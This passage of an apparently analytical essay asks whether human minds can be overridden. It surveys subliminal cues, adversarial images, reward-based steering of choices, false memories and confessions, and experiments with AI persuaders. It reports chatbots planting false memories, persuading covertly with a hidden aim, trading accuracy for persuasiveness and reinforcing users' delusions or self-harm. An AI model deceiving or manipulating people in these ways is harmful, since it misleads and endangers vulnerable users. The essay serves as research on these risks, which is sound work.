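Sending more information would be much harder. A hidden logo makes people think of a brand they already know, but an instruction to do something new requires them to combine several words correctly, and none of these experiments shows that people can do this with sentences they don't notice. The effects are also weak signals. If a sender used the polygon effect as a code, with one shape for yes and another for no, a choice that went the intended way 60% of the time would carry about 0.03 bits of information. Sending a single reliable yes or no would therefore take at least 35 sets of flashes, even if the effects added up perfectly. A cleverer sender could choose better words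 but would still have to send them through the same channel.

Some researchers have tried to make hidden messages work on people who don't already have the relevant desire. Veltkamp, Custers and Aarts (2010) argued that pairing hidden words about drinking with pleasant words could motivate people to drink even when they weren't thirsty. But attempts to make people like something by pairing it with pleasant things have largely failed when researchers kept people from consciously noticing the pairs. It would be simpler to wait until the desire was already there. A system that could detect when someone was thirsty, lonely or about to give in could time its message for that moment. This would make hidden messages more profitable, but they still wouldn't work on anyone who was firmly opposed.

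None of these experiments tried to get people to do something they opposed. Researchers measured choices between drinks, liking for polygons and moves in a game, where people had little reason to prefer one option. If a hidden word can barely affect those, it is very unlikely to overcome a firm objection. A persuader also loses a lot by hiding the words, since people get far more information from a sentence they can read. A persuader loses much less by hiding the purpose of a conversation, as a chatbot can.

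## Inputs that change perception, memory or the brain without consent

Subliminal messages fail mostly because they are so faint. But some inputs that people can easily see do affect them without their consent, and flashing light is the clearest example.

### Flashing light

On December 16, 1997, Japanese television broadcast an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* that included a few seconds of flashing light. Ambulances took about 685 viewers to hospital, nearly all of them children. Many had had seizures, most for the first time. Willpower would not have protected them while they kept looking at the screen.

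Later counts of affected children reached about 12,000. Benjamin Radford and Robert Bartholomew argued in 2001 that most of these cases were mass psychogenic illness rather than a reaction to the light. In mass psychogenic illness, people develop real symptoms after hearing that others have fallen ill.

Only about one person in 4,000 is prone to seizures from flashing light, though the risk is higher in childhood and adolescence. A seizure is a burst of abnormally synchronized activity in the brain, which interrupts what the person is doing and may leave them unconscious. Flashing light can therefore incapacitate some people, but the seizures it causes can't be used to direct what they do.

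Flashing images can be used as a weapon against someone known to be vulnerable. In December 2016 a Twitter user sent a flashing animation to the journalist Kurt Eichenwald, who has epilepsy, and he had a seizure. The sender chose whom to injure and how, but did not control what Eichenwald did.

### Pictures that fool machines and people

An image classifier is a program that takes the color values of a picture's pixels and gives a probability for each category, such as "bear" or "truck". A small change to one pixel changes these probabilities slightly. Anyone with access to the program's internal workings can calculate which small change to each pixel in a picture of a bear would most raise the probability of "truck", make all the changes at once, and repeat. The resulting picture, called an adversarial example, still looks to a person like a bear with some faint static, but the program gives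 a high probability to "truck".

Nobody has that kind of access to a human brain, but a picture designed to fool several classifiers often fools another that the designer has never seen. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such pictures would also fool people. The researchers altered photographs to fool ten classifiers at once, and showed them to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second each, followed by random patterns. People then had to say, for example, whether they had seen a cat or a dog.

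People made more mistakes when the alteration to a picture favored the wrong answer than when the researchers turned the same alteration upside down, which should have spoiled the picture about as much. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), whose first experiment seems to use the same data, reports a difference of between 4 and 9 percentage points. The pictures generally did not fool people who had unlimited time.

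Veerabadran and colleagues then looked for weaker effects without a time limit. In one experiment, 389 people compared two altered versions of the same picture. For example, the picture showed neither a cat nor a truck, one version was altered toward "cat" and the other toward "truck", and people had to say which looked more like a cat. Even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255, people chose the intended version 52% of the time. A classifier not used to design the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. People's choices also depended on whether the question was about cats or trucks, so they were not just picking the clearer picture.

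Two percentage points above chance is a tiny effect, and people rarely misidentified an altered picture when they saw it alone. The researchers worry that small effects could add up over a large audience, for example if altered pictures made a politician look slightly more trustworthy. They tested only categories such as cats and trucks, so nobody knows whether that would work.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) produced much larger effects with a better model of human vision. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, they altered pictures of animals using classifiers made harder to fool by training on adversarial examples. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from nine possible answers. About 90% of the answers did not match the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with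 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size designed with an ordinary classifier had almost no effect. Varying the viewing time between a tenth and eight-tenths of a second made little difference.

These alterations were small compared with the difference between two unrelated photographs, but they were visible. They changed a typical pixel by about 20 levels out of 255, ten times the smallest change Veerabadran's team used. *L-WISE* (2024), which uses a similar method to make pictures easier for learners to classify, describes the added features as "hallucinations" because they show things that were never in front of the camera. Someone who sees a dog after a computer has drawn faint dog features into a picture is partly seeing what is there. Elsayed and colleagues had anticipated this problem. If an alteration convinces a person who has unlimited time to look, it is hard to say whether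 it has fooled them or changed what the picture shows.

The nine fixed answers may also exaggerate the effect, because participants could not give other answers, such as "a turtle with something odd on its shell". Researchers had already argued about this with other kinds of adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people can anticipate how a machine will label these images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* objected that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as color, and found that agreement with the machines fell almost to chance in better-controlled experiments.

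Software can also tailor pictures to individuals. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated ambiguous handwritten digits, which one person might read as a 3 and another as a 5. After 18 people had each classified about 500 of them, the researchers tuned a model to each person and made new ambiguous digits that two particular people should read differently. When a pair did split between the two intended digits, tailoring modestly increased, by about 12%, how often each person chose the digit intended for them.

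### Steering choices with rewards

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a system to influence what people do rather than what they see. It needed far more practice than human volunteers could provide, so they built an artificial player that imitated the recorded choices of 484 people. The system practiced on this player to learn which rewards pushed it toward the desired choices, and was then tested on real people.

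In the main game, people chose between two squares 100 times and won a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. The system decided before each choice which squares would pay. It had to get people to favor one square while making each pay on exactly 25 turns. The 157 players chose that square 70% of the time. The system had placed many of the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose it, so the player never saw them.

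The researchers also tried two other games:

- In a test of self-control, people had to press a key for a common symbol but not for a rare one. When the system chose the order of the symbols, people made 11.7 errors on average over 350 turns, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.
- In a trust game, people decided how much money to hand to a partner. The experimenters tripled it, and the partner returned a share. The system, playing the partner, returned generous amounts at first, then much less, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner who returned random shares. When the researchers gave it the goal of equal earnings instead, the results became fairer.

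None of the players had an objection to the target square. They were trying to find the better square and drew a sensible conclusion from the rewards they saw, so the system misled them by controlling that evidence. It also controlled their pay, which a chatbot usually doesn't do.

In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analyzed the two-square game and the self-control test, and classed 36% of people as resistant to steering. They could partly predict how susceptible each person would be before the steering began (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.60), which would help anyone looking for easy targets.

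A strategy devised by people worked about as well as the trained system. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* announced a contest to find the best way of steering people in the two-square game, with the same limit of 25 rewards per square. The winners, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, described their strategy in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025). It was based on a hunch that people like regularity. The target square gave a reward on every second choice, then every third, and so on, but the pattern stopped if the player tried the other square. Players chose the target 69.8% of the time, and those who were more strongly biased tended to earn less.

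The similar results are some evidence that a machine won't easily find weaknesses people have missed. But the trained system was tiny by current standards, with at most ten internal units in its model of the player, so a much larger model might find better strategies.

### Sentences that raise or lower brain activity

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, scanned five people reading 1,000 six-word sentences. They used the scans to train a model, based on the early language model GPT-2 XL, to predict how strongly a sentence would activate the brain's language areas. They then used the model to rank about 1.8 million other sentences, and picked the 250 with the highest predictions and the 250 with the lowest.

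In three new people, the first set produced a response 85.7% stronger than ordinary sentences did, and the second set produced one 97.5% weaker. In four more people, who read the sentences in blocks of one type while being scanned, the first set's response was 12.9% stronger and the second set's was 56.6% weaker. The direction of the effect seems reliable, but its size depends heavily on the method.

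The sentences that raised activity were odd, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will," while those that lowered it were bland, such as "We were sitting on the couch." The response depended largely on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was, so the model had probably selected sentences that were harder or easier to read. People can hardly avoid that effort once they look at the words, and in this narrow sense the sentences affect the brain without consent. But the average activity of the language areas is a single number, and raising it does not determine what the reader will believe or do.

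Less is known about hidden changes to pictures. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) states that the effect of targeted noise on responses in people's visual areas is unknown.

### False memories

Memory is easier to change than most people expect. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car accident. They asked some how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked others the same question with the word "hit". A week later, 32% of the first group and 14% of the second remembered broken glass, though the film had shown none.

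Later experiments planted memories of whole events. In 1995 Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people four short accounts of their childhood, all said to come from a relative. One, about getting lost in a shopping mall, was invented. Six came to remember it at least partly. Gillian Murphy and her colleagues repeated the experiment with 123 people in 2023 and found a rate of 35%. Other researchers have used doctored photographs, such as one showing the participant as a child in a hot-air balloon. In 2017 Alan Scoboria and his colleagues scored transcripts from eight such studies by the same rules. Of 423 people, 30% had a false memory, and another 23% accepted that the event had happened but didn't remember it.

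Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported a much higher rate in 2015. Over three interviews, students were told that, according to their parents, they had committed a crime in early adolescence, such as theft or assault, and that the police had been involved. The interviewer mixed in true details, such as a friend's name, asked the students to picture the scene, and said that most people could remember if they tried hard enough. By Shaw and Porter's scoring, 21 of 30 students (70%) developed a false memory of the crime.

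In 2018 Kimberley Wade, Maryanne Garry and Kathy Pezdek recoded the data using a method that separates remembering an event from believing it happened. They put the rate of false memories at 26 to 30%, in line with earlier studies. Shaw defended the original scoring. The lower figure is the better estimate of how many students remembered a crime. The distinction may matter less to someone who wants a confession, since a person who only believes they are guilty may also confess.

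False beliefs about the past can change behavior. In a 2008 experiment, Elke Geraerts and her colleagues falsely told people that egg salad had made them ill as children. Those who came to believe it ate less egg salad, even four months later. False memories are fairly easy to weaken. In 2021, Aileen Oeberst and her colleagues greatly reduced them by explaining that memories can come from family stories or photographs, and that repeated questioning can create false ones.

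### False confessions

In 1996 Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel had students type letters on a computer and warned them not to touch the ALT key. The computer then crashed, and the experimenter accused them of pressing the key. All were innocent, but 69% signed a confession. All the students who had typed fast and heard a supposed witness say she saw them press it signed, and 65% of them believed they were guilty.

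Students accused of hitting a wrong key had little reason to trust their own memory, because people can easily do that without noticing. In 2005 Melissa Russano and her colleagues instead accused students of deliberately sharing answers on a test. Of the innocent students, 6% signed a confession when the interrogator used no special tactics, and 43% did when he both played down the offense and offered a deal.

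Of all these results, the false confessions to cheating come closest to an override, because signing one is a purposeful act against one's own interests. But the interrogator obtained them by falsely accusing students, pressuring them and offering them a way out. Most of the innocent students still refused to sign.

### Chatbots that plant false details

In 2024 Samantha Chan and her colleagues, including Loftus, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Some then answered questions, five of them misleading, on a form or in conversation with a chatbot that ran on a large language model. The chatbot agreed with people's mistakes and elaborated on them. It produced 1.7 times as many false memories as the form, and more than three times as many as people had without a misleading interview. It misled people on about 36% of the answers, and they had just as many false memories a week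 later.

The form used the same misleading questions, so the chatbot's replies seem to have made the questions more effective. In another experiment, published by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues in 2025, chatbots slipped false statements into conversations about articles people had just read, which also increased false memories. These false memories were of minor details that nobody had reason to defend. Persuading someone that they have committed a crime takes more preparation, including true facts about their life, but a chatbot that people confide in would already have many of those facts.

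### How far each result is from an override

The table orders the main results by what the sender controls.

| What the sender controls | Example | How many were affected | Why it falls short of a reliable override |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breakdown of brain activity | Flashing light | About 1 person in 4,000 is at risk | It stops action but cannot direct it |
| The level of activity in language areas | Tuckute and colleagues | Averages rose and fell in two groups, of three and four people | It produces no particular belief or act |
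| A percept, with tiny changes | Veerabadran and colleagues | 52% of choices, against 50% by chance | People still recognized the picture |
| A percept, with larger changes | Gaziv and colleagues | 60% of answers, against 11% by chance | People only named what they saw |
| A memory of a childhood event | Scoboria and colleagues | 30% of people | It requires false information |
| A minor choice | Dezfouli and colleagues | 70% of choices, against 50% by chance | Nobody opposed the choice |
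| A purposeful act | Russano and colleagues | 6 to 43% of innocent people | It requires false accusations and pressure |

The percentage of answers that match the target doesn't measure how many people saw it. If 60% match, everyone may be seeing it some of the time, or some people may be seeing it nearly always.

A sender might try to use control over what people perceive or remember to control what they do, for example by altering a road sign so that drivers misread it, or by planting a memory that a friend is a thief. This could do serious harm, but it would be deception, like Orne's gun that looks like a cigarette lighter.

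### Inputs that nobody would have designed

The altered pictures support the expectation that AI will find strange new ways to influence the mind. When Elsayed and colleagues began their work, researchers generally assumed that pictures designed to fool machines had no effect on human perception. Five years later, Gaziv and colleagues could change most people's answers with alterations so small that random noise of the same size would hardly matter. No artist would have found these alterations by hand, and the researchers didn't need access to anybody's brain, only a classifier that resembled human vision closely enough. They expect better models to reveal more. A century of failed human attempts is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that minds can't be hacked, at least for perception.

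These discoveries are less strange than they sound, because all of the inputs work through the brain's ordinary responses. None resembles a noise that makes the listener do something unrelated to it. Pictures that make people see a dog contain doglike features, the sentences that activate language areas are awkward to read, and the system that steered choices relied on people's habit of repeating choices that were rewarded. When Tuckute and colleagues let software rewrite sentences freely instead of choosing existing ones, it often produced something like a list of words. This approach raised activity in two people by 57% but could not lower it.

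Optimization also requires a good model of whatever the designer wants to control. Researchers had huge collections of labeled photographs, brain scans for 1,000 sentences and the recorded choices of hundreds of players. They have no comparable data on people doing things they firmly oppose. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that a model predicts poorly when a system pushes people into situations the original data did not cover, and anyone trying to design an override would face this problem from the start.

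## Experiments with AI persuaders

If AI surpasses humans at any kind of influence, it will probably do so first at ordinary persuasion. Language models learn from huge amounts of argument, and researchers can check within minutes whether a conversation has changed someone's opinion. By contrast, nobody has much data on people doing things they firmly oppose.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

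In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. They paid 6,923 people from the survey site Prolific to take part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. The table gives the average shift compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

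| Persuaders | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 13 to 14 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After the AI beat them, they could practice against it and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but this coaching did not significantly improve their results. Once the researchers allowed for chance, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI did on average.

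These results are evidence against some skeptics' view that persuasion has a low skill ceiling, at least for arguments in text. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. But someone who moved from 45 to 55 on the scale would count as a convert, and few people have firm views on a policy that a survey happens to ask about.

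In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. This shows that AI can affect what people do with real money. It doesn't show whether AI can overcome firm opposition, because hardly anyone is firmly opposed to giving a few pence to a children's charity.

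The effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

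### Why the AI systems did better

The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. With these limits, the systems made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across the groups of human and AI persuaders.

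People who blame the hypnotists for past failures expect AI to discover principles of influence that humans have missed. In these experiments, AI seems to have won mainly by making more arguments in the same time. The limit on length may have been slightly unfair to the AI systems, because the researchers had told them to persuade people with facts, and another strategy might suit short messages better.

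An earlier and larger project had already compared possible sources of AI's persuasive power. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. These participants were also paid volunteers, and the outcome was again a stated opinion. The project tested four factors:

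- Information: telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values did less well than facts.
- Training: the researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's opinion. The persuader then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small model from about 6 points to 9, but the average gain for the leading models of the time was only 0.6.
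- Personalization: giving the model information about the listener, such as their age, politics and reasons for their view, added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1.
- Size: each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added about 1.6 points.

The training result is the closest test so far of whether software could find irresistible messages by trial and error. Selecting replies with data from more than 56,000 conversations made the models more persuasive, but nowhere near irresistible. The personalization result counts against the idea that AI could find such a message for each person by tailoring what it says. However, the researchers gave the models only a few facts about each person, and a chatbot that someone has confided in for years would know far more.

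About 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. Its success does not seem to have come from lying, since telling another model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, people were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false. Some of the measured effect therefore came from false information, and that part was deception rather than override.

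AI can also persuade people of conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower belief, but a later correction reversed the increase. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories. The participants had no settled view to begin with, and the persuasion seems to have depended on what they thought was true.

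### From opinions to actions

People's opinions don't predict their actions well. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They counted a signature only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

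The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most petition signatures. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. In an exploratory analysis, opinions changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. The AI therefore seems to have been best at getting people to do something they already favored, which does not require overriding their will.

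Loyalty to a political party is closer to a settled commitment. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes experiments in which chatbots argued for one candidate in a national election. A conversation of about six minutes moved Americans' support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, and even people with strong party loyalties shifted. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), all participants knew they were talking to an AI. An effect of this size could matter in a close election, but a voter whose support for a candidate rises from 10 to 14 will almost certainly still vote for the other one.

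Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. It may also be easier to weaken a conviction than to build one. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, but attempts to increase it failed.

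### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

An AI persuader might be more effective if it talked with someone over a longer period and hid its aim. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without disclosing that aim. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third did the same and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

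The covert chatbot shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

This is good evidence that a chatbot has little effect on political opinions if it argues only when users raise a relevant subject. It is weaker evidence about hidden persuasion in general, because the two groups received very different amounts of argument. People who use a chatbot for recipes and emails may rarely mention economic policy. A chatbot could bring up the subject itself, but its users would then be more likely to notice the persuasion. The experiment measured only an opinion, so it can't show whether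 eight weeks of hidden influence could get anyone to act against a commitment.

Outside experiments, AI persuaders have trouble getting people to listen. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that when one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections had chatbots text voters, only 1.7% replied. None of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on such operations reached a sizeable real audience, and many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms and still did worse than the polls predicted. This last argument is weak because polls can be wrong for many reasons and AI-generated advertisements don't converse with voters as chatbots do.

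Knowing that the persuader is a machine protects people less than some skeptics assume. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They apparently saw little point in arguing with something they thought could not change its mind.

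Telling people what the AI has been instructed to do helps more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a card, shown before the chat, that told people the AI would try to persuade them and gave its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 political issues in the study. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a general warning offered some protection. These results suggest that AI persuasion depends partly on people's willingness to take what the AI says at face value, and that people can choose not to.

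### Delusions and self-harm

Some people talk to chatbots for hours a day, over months, and a few have come to serious harm. Researchers can't ethically try to reproduce this, so the evidence comes from patients, chat logs and lawsuits.

In the best-documented case, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, treated a 26-year-old woman who had come to believe that her dead brother had left a digital version of himself that she could unlock through ChatGPT. Nautilus' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026) quotes the chatbot's reply: "You're not crazy. You're at the edge of something." She had never had a psychotic episode, but she had been sleeping badly and taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis. The psychiatrists say it is unclear how often chatbots cause psychosis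 and how often they worsen an existing problem.

Keith Sakata, another psychiatrist at UCSF, reported treating 12 patients in 2025 with psychosis-like symptoms connected to long chatbot use. According to *Chatbot psychosis*, most were young adults with underlying vulnerabilities. A series like this shows that the problem exists, but it has no comparison group, so nobody knows how many similar patients would have become ill without a chatbot or how many similar people used one heavily and stayed well.

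Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reports that chatbots in the chat logs frequently reinforced users' delusional and even dangerous beliefs. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) modeled how users and chatbots influenced each other in such conversations. The user's influence on the chatbot lasted for about four messages, and the chatbot's influence on the user lasted for about nine. The strongest and steadiest influence on the chatbot was its own earlier messages. A chatbot may therefore keep agreeing with a strange idea after the user who introduced it has begun to doubt it.

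*Technological folie à deux* (2025) describes this as a feedback loop, and adds that chatbots' behavior often encourages people to treat them as companions. But there is little direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as humanlike makes people easier to influence. In one study, seeing the chatbot as intelligent predicted changes in belief better than seeing it as conscious did.

Cause and effect are hard to separate even when the timing is clear. In *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, Pierre says that people without previous psychological problems typically get into trouble after using chatbots for hours, often instead of sleeping or eating. Lack of sleep can bring on psychotic symptoms, but the early stages of psychosis or mania can also keep someone up all night talking to a chatbot. The Savvy Gamer's *Is AI Causing Psychosis?* describes a 2026 survey in which young adults at higher risk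 of psychosis were more likely to report delusion-related conversations with chatbots. This could mean chatbots raise the risk, people at risk seek out such conversations, or both.

### Company estimates and lawsuits

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so these percentages come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

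Those are large numbers of people in trouble, but they aren't estimates of how many ChatGPT harmed. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia. If the rate were the same among ChatGPT's users, more than 2.5 million of them would have had it already, so all 560,000 could have been ill before they used ChatGPT. The figures are also consistent with the chatbot having made thousands of people ill. To tell which is true, researchers would need to follow people from before they started using chatbots, or compare psychosis rates among otherwise similar people who use them different amounts.

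The lawsuits involve the same dispute. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his death. OpenAI replied that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help. Both accounts could be true, because a person already at risk might still have lived if a chatbot had not made things worse.

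Another suit concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his belief that she was part of a plot against him. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with one of them. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide what caused his death.

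Even a verdict against a company would not establish that its chatbot had overridden anyone's will. A court can hold a company responsible for contributing to a vulnerable person's death, just as courts could convict dishonest hypnotists without deciding whether hypnosis is irresistible.

### Whether these users were hacked

Some writers treat these cases as proof that humans can be hacked. A popular slang term for this is "one-shotted", meaning beaten with a single blow, and Tadepalli quotes Elon Musk predicting in October 2026 that it will happen to many people. These writers argue that chatbots have already used text alone to change some people's most basic beliefs about reality, including people with no psychiatric history. Some of those people then destroyed their relationships or their lives. The companies had trained their systems to be helpful and agreeable, and the delusions were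 an unintended side effect, so a system that tried to control people might do much worse.

The strongest part of this argument is that the effects were accidental. Optimizing for something else, such as users' approval, evidently produced an influence nobody had asked for. The cases also show that people can be most at risk when they don't feel they are facing a persuader. For example, someone who would argue with a salesperson may welcome a companion that agrees with everything.

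But the cases don't pass the tests for a reliable override. It is usually unclear whether the chatbot's messages caused the delusion. The users were not firmly opposed to what they came to believe, and many, like the woman who hoped to reach her dead brother, wanted it to be true. Serious harm also appears to be rare among users. The chatbot mostly followed the user's own ideas, whereas a hacker would have to choose the belief or the act.

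Most people have a very strong commitment to staying alive, but people in a suicidal crisis often feel torn between wanting to live and wanting to die. A chatbot that encourages the wish to die could therefore lead to someone's death without overriding a firm decision, and the same person might well have lived if it had encouraged the wish to live. The danger is just as serious, and it gives companies a strong reason to design chatbots that protect people in crisis.

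No one yet knows whether a chatbot could deliberately steer a vulnerable user toward a goal of its own. It would have advantages that Palle Hardrup's accomplice in Copenhagen had, including constant access to a lonely person with delusions to exploit. The experiments on misleading interviews showed that it could also plant false details in people's memories. Even if it succeeded, it would probably reach only the small minority already at risk.

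### Hypnotizability and AI influence

Nobody seems to have tested whether highly hypnotizable people are easier for an AI to influence. Recent papers that connect hypnosis with language models mostly compare how hypnotized brains and models process information, which doesn't show who is more easily influenced by a chatbot.

Hypnotizability is probably only weakly related to how easily AI persuades someone. AI systems change opinions mainly by giving people many factual claims, which are not much like the suggestions on a hypnotizability scale. Earlier studies also found little consistent connection between hypnotizability and other kinds of social influence. The relationship could be stronger for delusions, because people who vividly experience what is suggested to them might find fantastical claims from a chatbot unusually convincing, but this is speculative.

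The experiment would be cheap. Researchers could give people an online suggestibility test and have them talk to a persuasive AI a week later. A study with 1,000 participants would have a good chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.09 between people's suggestibility and how much their opinions changed.

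## Whether human limits bind a much smarter persuader

No hypnotist, advertiser, intelligence agency or AI system is known to have found a reliable way to override a human mind. Whether a much smarter machine would also fail depends on why the others did. They may have been limited by the listener, by the channel of communication or by their own abilities, and only the first two would limit a smarter persuader just as much.

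### Three kinds of limit

Listeners have their own motives, check what people tell them and can leave. The student nurses stopped responding to suggestions after hearing that doctors thought them gullible, which gave them a reason to resist that more skillful suggestions would also have had to overcome. The freedom to leave is a weaker protection, because it helps only people who want to leave.

A persuader can send only as much information as the channel can carry. The linguist Christophe Coupé and his colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech carries about 39 bits per second in most languages. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, so just specifying whether each one should be active would take about 70 years of nonstop talking. Video could be much faster, because the optic nerve can carry roughly ten million bits per second, which would cut the time to under two and a half hours.

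A persuader can change what people do without setting every neuron in their brains. Shouting "Fire!" takes a second and can empty a theater, because the audience already knows how to respond. A channel as narrow as speech or text therefore mostly restricts persuaders to triggering responses that listeners already have. It also restricts what persuaders can learn about their listeners, because a typed reply reveals what someone chose to write but very little about the connections in the brain that produced it.

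Human persuaders know little about most listeners, tire quickly and get few attempts. AI has already escaped some of these limits. It beat elite debaters largely because it could make more arguments in the same time, which is still ordinary persuasion.

Greater intelligence wouldn't remove every difficulty for the persuader. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) studies a persuader who has a collection of true facts and must choose which to reveal. One fact can change what another implies. For example, a suspect's fingerprints on a safe look bad until the jury learns that he installed it. Wojtowicz proved that deciding whether any selection would raise the listener's belief above a given level is NP-complete, which means that a proposed selection is easy to check, but no known method finds a successful one quickly in every case. Fifty facts allow more than 10<sup>15</sup> selections.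 The result concerns the worst case, though, and Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is sometimes easy. A persuader can also settle for a good selection instead of the best one.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years and become so capable that present arguments about what it can't do will be irrelevant. This is a good reply to arguments that persuaders know too little or work too slowly, but a weaker one to arguments based on the listener's limits, because improving the AI doesn't change the person it is talking to.

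### What a failed search proves

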